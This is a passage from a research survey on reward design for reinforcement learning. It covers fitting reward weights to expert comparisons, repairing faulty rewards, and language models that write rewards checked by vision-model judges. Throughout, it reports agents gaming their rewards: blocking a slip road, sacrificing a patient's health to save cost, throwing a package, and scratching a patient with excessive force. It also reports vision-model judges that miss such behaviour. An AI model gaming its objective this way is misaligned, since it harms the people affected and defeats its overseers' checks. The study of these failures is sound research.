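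$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_k^{(1)}) - G(\tau_k^{(2)})]\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the expert chose the first trajectory and −1 if the expert chose the second, and α sets how sharply tanh rises. The loss is 1 minus this average. A pair the reward ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, and a badly misranked pair adds almost 2.

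The table compares the two losses at α = 1. The "pull" is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair moves the weights.

| Return of the chosen run minus the rejected run | Cross-entropy loss | Pull | Soft-TAC loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

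In the last row, the reward disagrees with the expert's ranking by a wide margin. This pair's gradient with respect to the weights is more than 5,000 times as large under cross-entropy as under Soft-TAC. The smaller gradient is an advantage if the expert made a mistake, but a drawback if the expert was right and the current weights are badly wrong. Soft-TAC treats both cases the same way, so it could nearly ignore the only pair in the dataset that reveals a serious fault in the reward.

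Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the advantage with five items whose features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reward with a single weight. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher number and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. Cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of about 0.53, where the wrong comparison balances the four correct ones. With Soft-TAC, the weight reached 2.3 after 40 passes through the data and was still rising. But both weights put the five items in the same order. If this were the whole reward, an agent would have the same best policy under either weight. The larger weight would matter only if the reward had other terms that stayed fixed.

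### Two theorems about a limit

Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about Soft-TAC, both in the limit as α goes to infinity and tanh becomes a step from −1 to 1.

Theorem 1 assumes that the expert's answers contain no errors and that the program can represent at least one reward that ranks every compared pair correctly. Under these assumptions, a reward minimises the loss if and only if it ranks all of those pairs as the expert does. In the limit, each correctly ranked pair adds 0 to the loss and each misranked pair adds 2, so the total is 0 only when no pair is misranked.

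Theorem 2 allows errors. Some pairs may be harder to judge than others, but the chance of a wrong answer has to stay below 50% for every pair. If some reward matches all the error-free preferences, then the same reward minimises the expected loss with or without the errors. The proof relies on the fact that a pair's losses under the two possible answers always add up to 2. If the loss would be L with the right answer, and the expert errs with probability η, the expected loss is

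$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2-L) = 2\eta + (1-2\eta)L$$

This is lowest when L is lowest, as long as η is below one half. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property.

The experiments are outside this limit because they all use α = 1, the value that standard cross-entropy assumes, to keep the two losses consistent. Large weights have the same effect as a large α, so a fit can move towards the limit, but the theorems don't show how close it gets. Theorem 2 is also about the average over an unlimited supply of comparisons, and one experiment had only 118. Theorem 1 treats all rewards that match the comparisons as equally good, including any that an agent can't learn from.

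### Fitted rewards against standard ones

Muslimani and colleagues tested both losses on Lunar Lander and on two simulated robots, Reacher (an arm that has to touch a target) and Hopper (a single leg that has to hop forwards). In Lunar Lander, the reward was a weighted sum of the eight features from the tuning study. For the robots, a neural network computed the reward from the raw state and action, so nobody had to choose features.

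| Task and measure | Preferences | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 148 pairs from one researcher | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, true return | About 9,900 pairs from each of 7 people | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, true return | About 5,700 pairs from each of 6 people | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

None of the differences between the two losses is statistically significant. The one-sided p-values are 0.29, 0.055 and 0.40.

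In Lunar Lander, the researchers fitted ten rewards with each loss and trained agents on each one. The cross-entropy results have a mean of 0.5000 and a standard error of 0.1667, which is possible only if agents landed every time under five of the rewards and never under the other five. All ten rewards had alignment scores between 0.80 and 0.85, so a practitioner who fitted one reward could not have told from its score whether an agent trained on it would land. Each reward had only one training run, so some of the failures may reflect bad luck in training rather than a bad reward.

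Soft-TAC's average was close to that of practitioners who tuned the weights with the score (0.63) and significantly better than that of practitioners who tuned without it (0.20).

The datasets for the two robots are smaller than their numbers of pairs suggest. Each person had rated between 113 and 159 clips for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, and the researchers made a pair from every two clips with different ratings. Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people in Reacher and three of the six in Hopper, but one person's data accounts for more than half of the average gap in Reacher.

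### Fast, aggressive and timid racing

The losses differed most clearly in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, where the researchers fixed the features and all but one or two of the weights in advance.

For fast driving, the program learned only the weight on progress along the track. The researchers took 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, without any human judgment of the driving. They then trained agents to drive all 552 cars in the game.

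| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress weight | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average best lap | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |
| Incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

The seven-second gap between the two losses is large for a racing game, and the advantage carried over to a track that the preference data didn't include. Better agreement with the preferences can't explain the gap, because the alignment scores were 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, a difference of only a few pairs. Six Soft-TAC fits to the same data all scored 0.97 with weights from 3.9 to 8.2, so the comparisons barely determined how large the weight should be.

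Raising the progress weight while every other term stayed the same made progress count for more in the total reward, so the cars drove faster. A practitioner could have tried raising that weight by hand, but the experiment did not include a comparison with hand tuning.

For driving styles, the program learned two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions, from 118 pairs. According to the paper's main text, these preferences were based on indicators such as collisions and leaving the track. According to its appendix, experts ranked the races from video, without seeing any measurements. Both accounts can be true if the experts were looking for those signs in the videos.

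With preferences for aggressive driving, Soft-TAC agents averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with 19 for cross-entropy and 9 for the default reward. They left the track about twice as often as either, but didn't try to overtake more often or finish in better positions than the default agents. With preferences for timid driving, they averaged one collision, compared with 2.5 and 4.4 for the other two.

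All the fitted timid rewards have negative alignment scores, between −0.24 and −0.32. They disagree with the experts on more than 60% of the pairs but still led to the intended style, so rejecting them on their scores alone would have been a mistake. The fixed terms and the limits on the weights probably explain the negative scores. The program could only choose weights between 0 and 15, and the overtaking weight ended at 0 every time, so a penalty for overtaking might have fitted better.

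### Treating a written reward as evidence

Fitting a reward from comparisons alone ignores what the practitioner already knows. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose using the practitioner's reward as evidence of what the practitioner wants, without taking it literally. They assume that people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. A program can then work backwards to the rewards they may have meant:

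$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

The weights the designer wrote are w̃, and w is a candidate for the true weights. The vector φ̃ holds the feature totals of the behaviour the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means more trust in the designer, and Z(w) adjusts for all the other rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose a robot can reach its target over four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. The designer sets a penalty of 1 per dirt cell and 3 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt path. The designer never thought of lava, and the software happens to give it the same penalty as dirt. The table compares three possible true rewards, which are equally likely at first. In this example, β is 1, and half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each path.

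| True cost of dirt, grass, lava | Return on dirt | Return on grass | Chance that the designer's reward leads to dirt | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 47% |
| 1, 3, 100 | −4 | −6 | 88% | 47% |
| 1, 1, 1 | −4 | −2 | 12% | 6% |

The written reward is good evidence that grass is bad, but it provides no evidence about lava because the training environment had none. If the robot later finds a shortcut across one cell of lava, it will take it if it follows the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot score each path by its worst result under any remaining candidate reward, then choose the path with the highest score. The dirt path scores −4 and the lava path scores −100, so the robot stays on the dirt.

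In their grid-world tests, robots that planned this way reliably avoided lava when each type of terrain had its own feature, but did less well when a classifier that had never seen lava labelled the terrain first. The same caution would keep a robot away from a pot of gold that the designer hadn't mentioned. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that designers' errors are independent of one another. The researchers didn't test it with people.

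The Hungry-Thirsty study found that practitioners' errors are often systematic. P25's reward works when the food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. A program that modeled P25 as having seen only easy layouts could interpret the reward as evidence of what P25 wanted in those layouts. If it modeled P25 as having considered every layout, it would infer that P25 wanted the agent to drink forever.

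*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, describes the true reward as one the designer knows implicitly. This further assumption may hold for an engineer with a robot vacuum cleaner, but it fits badly when the designer and the domain expert are different people. A practitioner who writes a reward for ventilator settings doesn't implicitly know what a clinician knows.

### Searching for environments where the reward fails

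Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) develops a version of this in which the program asks by proposing a new environment.

1. The designer writes a reward for some starting environments.
2. The program uses the formula above to work out which true rewards are plausible.
3. It samples possible environments and picks the one where the designer's next reward should narrow down the candidates most.
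4. The designer sees what the current reward does there and revises it, and the process repeats.

The designer can revise the reward for all environments so far or write one for the new environment alone. The second option comes from Ratner and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method, which saved people time and reduced regret.

He and Dragan used a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, their choice of environments led to lower regret than choosing random or the most crowded ones. Earlier revisions of the reward had often already fixed the faults that appear on crowded roads, which are an obvious place to look. One proposed environment was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

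They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised their rewards over four rounds. Rewards from the assisted method led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The experts also gave some of their worst ratings to driving that broke none of the rules, including several near misses.

The method needs a simulator and a fast planner because it must solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and environment. The participants also judged the driving by their own preferences, so they acted as both practitioner and domain expert. In a real project, the domain expert could watch the proposed cases and say what is wrong with them, which may be easier than comparing hundreds of ordinary runs.

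### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g that a program adds to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy, such as the one currently in use or a rough imitation of a few human demonstrations. In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects runs from this policy and the reference policy, and asks which run in each pair is better. It then fits g by minimising

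$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{misranked}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{chosen}})^2\big]$$

A pair is "ranked correctly" if the original written reward orders its two trajectories as the expert does, and "misranked" otherwise. The total correction over a trajectory is g(τ). The λ₁ term penalizes changes to the reward on correctly ranked pairs. On misranked pairs, the λ₂ term penalizes raising the reward of the chosen trajectory, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Both terms weaken as data accumulates.

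An invented choice between three routes shows why the direction of the correction matters.

| Route | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C (reference policy) | 3 | 5 |

The first policy takes route A, and the expert prefers C. If the program lowers A's reward below 3, the next policy takes B, which is the best route. If it raised C's reward above 10 instead, the next policy would take C and might never try B. The method can also get stuck on B. If a fourth route had a true reward of 10 and a written reward of 2, the policy would settle on B. The expert would then confirm that B is better than C, and nothing would lead the program to the fourth route.

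The researchers tested the method on four tasks whose written rewards are known to produce bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
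| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, repair produced better policies than every alternative in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, it did as well as learning a reward from scratch. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine runs per method. In every task except traffic, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. No alternative was ever significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun.

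Learning a reward from scratch failed in the tomato task. After 1,800 comparisons, the program rewarded every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, so the agent stayed at a single plant. A learning program, like a person, can therefore make the error Marklund and colleagues describe of treating a means as an end.

All the preferences in these experiments came from a formula that used the true reward, because so many expert judgements would have cost too much. The simulated answers included random errors. In the tomato task, doubling the noise, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%, made results worse. Repair also failed there when the starting reward was a random neural network, so the written reward has to contain some useful information. The reference policy matters less, and a random one worked about as well. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired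 reward eventually made the policy worse.

A simpler repair is sometimes enough. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also add a learned correction to an existing reward, but they fit it with ordinary cross-entropy and no reference policy. In a simulated button-pressing task, retraining a reward learned from demonstrations on preferences stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%. A simple hand-written reward for moving the arm towards the object, and the object towards its goal, also worked well as a starting point in their robot tasks. In their main experiments, a scripted teacher supplied the preferences instead of a person.

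The same approach did badly in the tomato task. The agent kept going to the sprinkler, so the comparisons covered only the few tomatoes on the way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the approach works when the starting reward at least leads the agent towards the real goal.

### When is fitting better than tuning by hand?

Fitting a reward with a few weights takes no more work from the expert than tuning it with an alignment score. Both used the same 148 comparisons in Lunar Lander, and fitting saved the practitioner about 44 adjustments. Repair needs far more comparisons. At 20 seconds each, one round would take an expert about two hours in the tomato task and 35 hours in the pandemic task. However, the 6,241 pandemic pairs come from only 158 runs, which an expert could rank with roughly 930 comparisons in about five hours.

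A practitioner can still read a fitted reward if it is a weighted sum. In Lunar Lander, six of the ten Soft-TAC rewards, including the one with the highest alignment score, give the lander a small bonus for firing one of its engines. The expert probably did not want this, since they had sometimes preferred a crash that saved fuel. A practitioner who reads the weights can quickly notice the bonus and ask the expert about it. With reward repair, the practitioner can read only the written reward, because the correction is a neural network.

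Neither fitting nor tuning adds a feature that the practitioner left out. When comparisons depend on something that no feature measures, cross-entropy distorts the other weights to accommodate those comparisons, while Soft-TAC largely ignores the ones that the reward misranks badly. A neural network can find a missing feature only if the recorded states contain it. In assisted design, the designer may notice that a feature is missing because a proposed case looks wrong. Once the designer adds it, the program can reinterpret all the earlier rewards.

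A practitioner who fits a weighted sum can get a similar warning by looking at the pairs the fitted reward still misranks. The best Lunar Lander fit scored 0.88, so it misranked about nine of the 148 pairs. The expert could watch those nine again in a few minutes and say which of their preferences were mistakes and which depended on something the reward doesn't measure.

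## What do people still have to judge when a language model writes the reward?

People still have to judge the agent's behaviour. The methods in the last section fitted weights to comparisons or corrected a reward that a practitioner had written, whereas a language model can write the whole function, including its features and weights, from a sentence about the task. Agents trained on such rewards often score higher than those trained on rewards that specialists wrote. But an agent can score highly and still behave badly, and the vision models that now monitor agents in place of people often can't detect how hard a robot is pressing or how fast it is moving.

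### Eight rewards for pressing a button

The language model takes over writing the reward function in the trial-and-error loop that practitioners have long followed by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this loop for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button, using the method Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023).

1. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, but not the benchmark's own reward. It writes eight reward functions as Python programs.
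2. A program checks that each function runs. All eight pass.
3. A learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each reward for a million steps.
4. The simulator measures how often each agent succeeds. The best reward leads to 89% success and the worst to 0%.
5. The program keeps the best reward. It tells the language model how each part of that reward, such as the terms for reaching and pressing, changed during training, and the model writes a revised version.

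The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same description, and they ranged from useless to nearly good enough to solve the task. Eureka depends on trying many rewards and having a reliable way to pick the best.

The training statistics in step 5 also help. *Eureka* reports that the average score on a set of standard robot tasks fell by 28.6% when the language model saw only the task metric. Ma and colleagues tested the full method on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots. It matched or beat human-written rewards on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robotic hands.

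Before step 4 could work, someone had to judge what counts as success, because the simulator needs a definition of it. For a button, that takes a few lines of code. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that Eureka's need for such a definition is circular for harder tasks, since anyone who could write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward for it. The objection is fair for considerate driving or a natural walk, which nobody knows how to measure well, though it goes too far for tasks like chess, where winning is easy to define but too rare to learn from.

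### Replacing the task metric with a judge

Several methods use the judgement of a person or a vision-language model where Eureka uses a task metric.

| Method | What picks the best reward | What guides the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The task metric | The task metric and training statistics |
| Text2Reward | Nothing, because it writes one reward at a time | A person's comments on a video |
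| REvolve | People's choices between pairs of videos | Boxes that the same people tick |
| RDA | A vision-language model's scores for each part of the task | The same model's written criticism |

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show why comments on a video are useful. They told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down without specifying which way up. After watching the video, the user could say which way the body should face, and the language model rewrote the reward accordingly.

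Comments can also fix a reward that doesn't work. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to about 100% when the language model had started from an expert's reward for a similar task. The improvement was smaller when it had started without an example. The researchers gave the comments themselves, but they looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code.

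REvolve requires much more work from people. In each of seven rounds, ten volunteers each compared 20 pairs of videos that were 30 to 40 seconds long. That makes 1,400 comparisons for a full search, or about 14 hours of watching even if both videos in a pair play side by side. An Elo system, the kind used to rank chess players, turned the volunteers' choices into a score for each reward.

New evaluators then compared the finished agents. In simulated driving, REvolve's agent had an Elo score of 1575, close to a human driver's 1586 and far above the 1397 of an agent trained on an expert-designed reward. On the usual Elo scale, that 178-point lead means people would prefer REvolve's driving about 74% of the time.

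The human judges made a smaller difference. When a handwritten formula and training statistics replaced them, the driving score was 1529, so people would prefer the version with human judges about 57% of the time. The figure is about 60% for a running humanoid and a robotic hand opening a door. These results come from only two random seeds, and Hazra and colleagues had already written a usable formula for each task. People's judgement should matter more on tasks without such a formula.

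People also judged only the situations they saw. When the researchers retrained agents in heavier traffic with the best driving reward, the agents lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed the course. The researchers suspect the cause was the agents' vision, which sometimes missed oncoming cars.

Reward Design Agent (RDA) needs no human judges during the search. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model split each instruction into subtasks and score videos on each one. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's agent threw the package, and an early RDA agent leaned on it with its chest. Both got the package to the goal, so a task metric would have counted them as successes.

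RDA's vision model detected that the hands were barely touching the package. The language model then added a term equal to the smaller of the two hands' contact values and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by that term. Pushing with the chest or one hand no longer earned any reward for forward progress.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka's, but succeeded slightly less often. However, the instruction-following scores came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1. RDA searches for behaviour that a vision-language model rates highly and Eureka doesn't, so the comparison favours RDA. The package example is more convincing than the averages, because anyone can see the difference between pushing a package and throwing it.

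### Racing against GT Sophy

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* combines judgements from an alignment score, a vision model and a person. Its benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that specialists and game designers had refined over time. Muslimani and colleagues later used the same game to fit reward weights with Soft-TAC.

The system starts from one sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and runs for four rounds.

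1. A language model writes ten rewards.
2. A version of the TAC scores each reward against the preferences from earlier rounds, using the average reward per step instead of the return. The system keeps the five best.
3. It trains an agent on each of the five for about a fifth of GT Sophy's training time.
4. A vision-language model describes videos and recorded data from every pair of agents. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent, and the program ranks all five from these choices.
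5. One of the researchers watches the top agent and comments on it. The comments go back to the language model with the reward and its training statistics.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times and tested two simpler versions. The first wrote and trained only one reward per round, so it didn't need the TAC or the vision model. The second replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

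The researchers evaluated each final agent in races where it started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Final agents | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finishing place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
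| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and a human expert with more than 25 years of experience in the game series averaged 549 metres. The full system outraced GT Sophy in only three of ten runs.

The person's comments made the clearest difference. If they had no effect, a gap as large as 10 against 3 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Without the comments, later rounds tended to produce worse rewards, and the agents collided or left the track too often. The gap between the full system and the version with one reward per round is small enough to be due to chance.

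The TAC filter probably contributed little, though nobody tested the system without it. It never had more than 30 preferences to work with, and it needed about 100 to be useful.

To check the vision model, ten people who knew the game compared some of the same agents from video. Pairs of them agreed 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both the video and recorded data from the game. When it had only the video, as the people did, its agreement fell to 63%. The experiments used GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better from video alone.

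All 200 generated rewards that the researchers analysed had terms for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track, but 55% also rewarded the car for staying near the centre line. Knox and colleagues had found the same term in a published racing reward, whose designers acknowledged that it kept their cars off the best racing line. A racing driver would probably have objected to this term.

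The weights in the generated rewards were a bigger problem than the terms. By retuning the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the rewards correlate almost perfectly with the best one. They then retrained agents on two poor rewards with retuned weights. One agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more.

During a run, people provided only one sentence and up to four comments. Before the runs, the researchers had also prepared a clearly named and annotated list of the game's variables, and they reused GT Sophy's training settings. The system needed about five times as much training as a single GT Sophy agent. Human experts usually judge whether a racing agent is a good sport, but here the time spent in collisions and off the track replaced their judgement.

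### Preferences over imagined trajectories

Training dozens of agents is impossible when there is no good simulator and mistakes in the real world are dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* presents EARS, a method that designs the reward without training any agents. EARS resembles Shi and Knox's procedure for turning an expert's objectives into weights, but uses language models in place of people.

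One model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. In a structured conversation, they list possible objectives, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the restrictions and the hospital capacity. The models also estimate the possible range of each feature's total.

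The program then generates trajectories by drawing random totals from these ranges. A person might have to judge whether a low number of critical cases under a long lockdown is better than a higher number under looser rules. The two trajectories in each question differ in at most two features, and the program chooses the pair for which the current weights leave the preference most uncertain. It then fits the weights to the answers.

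No person answered any of these questions. In some tests, the preferences came from a formula derived from a known correct reward. In others, the language model Gemini 3 answered after reading another language model's description of the objectives.

The researchers compared EARS with direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same description and writes the reward itself. They used two goals for each task. The table covers the case where both methods had a very detailed description and a language model answered EARS's questions. It gives the TAC between each method's reward and the correct one, measured on 500 recorded runs.

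| Task and goal | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules: health, restrictions and political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic rules: health and restrictions only | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risks first | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment first | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway driving: speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway driving: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

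The second goal for each task closely resembles one of the faulty rewards in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair experiments. Direct prompting matched these second goals fairly well but did badly on the fuller goals, though not for lack of information. The pandemic description even specified how to weigh some harms against each other, for example that having one more person in a hundred critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown. Yet the resulting rewards agreed with the correct one on only about 43% of pairs, ignoring ties.

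With a vaguer description, of the kind a careful person might write, EARS did much better on insulin but still failed on the fuller highway goal. It scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the two insulin goals, while direct prompting scored 0.27 and 0.79. On the highway goal, it scored −0.03, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting.

In the tests where a formula supplied 2,000 preferences with simulated errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic goals, 0.74 and 0.71 on insulin, and 0.90 on average highway speed. These scores are probably too favourable, because the simulated preferences contained information about the test. The correct reward can't score an imagined trajectory, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 runs they later used to test EARS. The preferences from Gemini 3 don't have this problem.

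The conversation about features was useful. When the program drew random totals for the simulator's raw variables instead of for the features discussed, the scores on the pandemic and insulin goals all fell below 0.5.

The researchers didn't train agents on the final rewards, so the tests measure agreement, not how well an agent would behave. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether people can make sense of imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. For example, a doctor might struggle to compare two courses of treatment that no patient could have. Someone also has to write the description. The language models had to be told how many critical cases justify a lockdown, which is a political judgement.

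### Six methods and thirty design choices

Each of these methods looks good in its own paper, but the papers use different models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods under similar conditions. The researchers tested six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. All but one of the methods trained 40 agents per search.

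REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came behind RDA on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest. But this version of REvolve used the benchmark's own measures in place of human evaluators. Its success is therefore evidence for keeping a varied population of rewards, but it does not show whether human feedback helps.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

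- using the version of the agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the version at the end of training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

With 30 tests, one choice could easily have passed by chance. Many plausible ideas made no clear difference, including giving the language model tips on reward engineering. Booth and colleagues found that practitioners' intuitions about rewards are unreliable, and their intuitions about automating reward design seem no more reliable.

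Feedback between rounds also made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about as well on these tasks when it wrote them all at once as when it revised them over several rounds. More rounds helped on three of the harder tasks. The researchers think that later rounds mostly adjust weights and rarely change a reward's structure.

Revising the rewards didn't bring them closer to the benchmark's own, either. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the two over five rounds of four methods. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward hardly predicted the agents' scores, so the search was finding different ways to score well. The scores don't measure whether people would approve of the resulting behaviour.

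### Two raters and 257 clips

To find out, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents. They rated how fully each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew what the study was for. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

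| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple moving robots (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care of a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| All tasks | 257 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

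The overall averages are almost equal, but only because the disagreements in the two hardest sets cancel out. In the care tasks, the raters' average was higher than the benchmark's. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, and at that camera distance the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark had the contact data, so it was probably more accurate.

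The benchmark scored the humanoids higher than the raters did, and the raters were surely right, since a robot could earn most of the walking reward without walking. A low correlation between ratings and benchmark scores can therefore mean that the raters lack evidence or that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, and someone has to look at the task to find out which.

Even the benchmark's contact data didn't guarantee safe care. The policy that scratched an itch with more than 3 kilonewtons of force did well under the standard reward, which took too little account of what a patient would object to. It did poorly under a separate reward in the same benchmark that represents the patient's preferences.

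The study is small, and the two raters are more familiar with these tasks than most people. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion, on the 24 clips both rated, but only at 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 clips. The correlation for the care tasks is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. But some findings don't depend on fine distinctions. For the humanoids, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) looked clearly unnatural.

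### Saying how a task should be done

An instruction usually specifies a goal but leaves out most of how to achieve it. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot dog that should trot forwards but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It earns a high reward because it moves forwards. The paper's method uses feedback from a video model to search for better rewards, but people preferred its results to those of earlier methods in only 51% to 63% of comparisons.

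Vision models can enforce how a task is done only if someone has described it. RDA could flag the thrown package because the instruction said to maintain contact and push. If the instruction had asked only for the package to reach the goal, throwing it would have been acceptable. The researchers wrote the humanoid instructions because the benchmark had none. In a real project, the domain expert should write them. A carer would know that scratching has to be gentle, and that people often leave this out of the instruction until a robot gets it wrong.

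The expert also has to say how much existing benefit can be given up for the new behaviour. In Xiong and Tambe's *VORTEX* (2025), a language model turns requests such as giving elderly patients slightly more priority into an extra reward term, and the organisation's established objective stays in place. In one public health example, a round of changes raised coverage from 22.0% to 27.5% and lowered the main measure of benefit from 82.4 to 80.7. Only the people who run the programme can judge whether the extra coverage justifies that loss.

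### Checking the judge

A vision model's ratings are least reliable for high-scoring agents, which matter most. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on low-scoring agents. On high-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human raters' average difference stayed near 0.23 at every score level. If a search relies on such ratings, choosing between rewards will become harder as its agents improve.

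In *ROOT*, too, a video model's scores did not match the simulator's measure of success. For a robot dog that had to walk with a pacing gait, the video model gave agents from two methods the same average score, 4.39 out of 5, but the simulator's measure was 78% for one and 14% for the other. That measure multiplies survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so a robot that looks right but moves at the wrong speed can score very low. *RoboReward* (2026) found that vision-language models are far worse at judging robots' performance than at judging images or text.

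Better cameras solve only part of this problem. The BIRD researchers recommend giving a vision model the measurements the task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed. The Gran Turismo results support this, since recorded data raised the model's agreement with people from 63% to 74%. But a practitioner has to know which measurements to record. A clinician can say that contact force matters and how much of it hurts, which neither a vision model nor a human rater can work out from a distant video of an arm.

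People also have to check the inputs to the model that judges the results. In the BIRD study, the vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and rendered the clips again, and they also found incorrect task descriptions. An automated search would have kept tuning its rewards to those scores.

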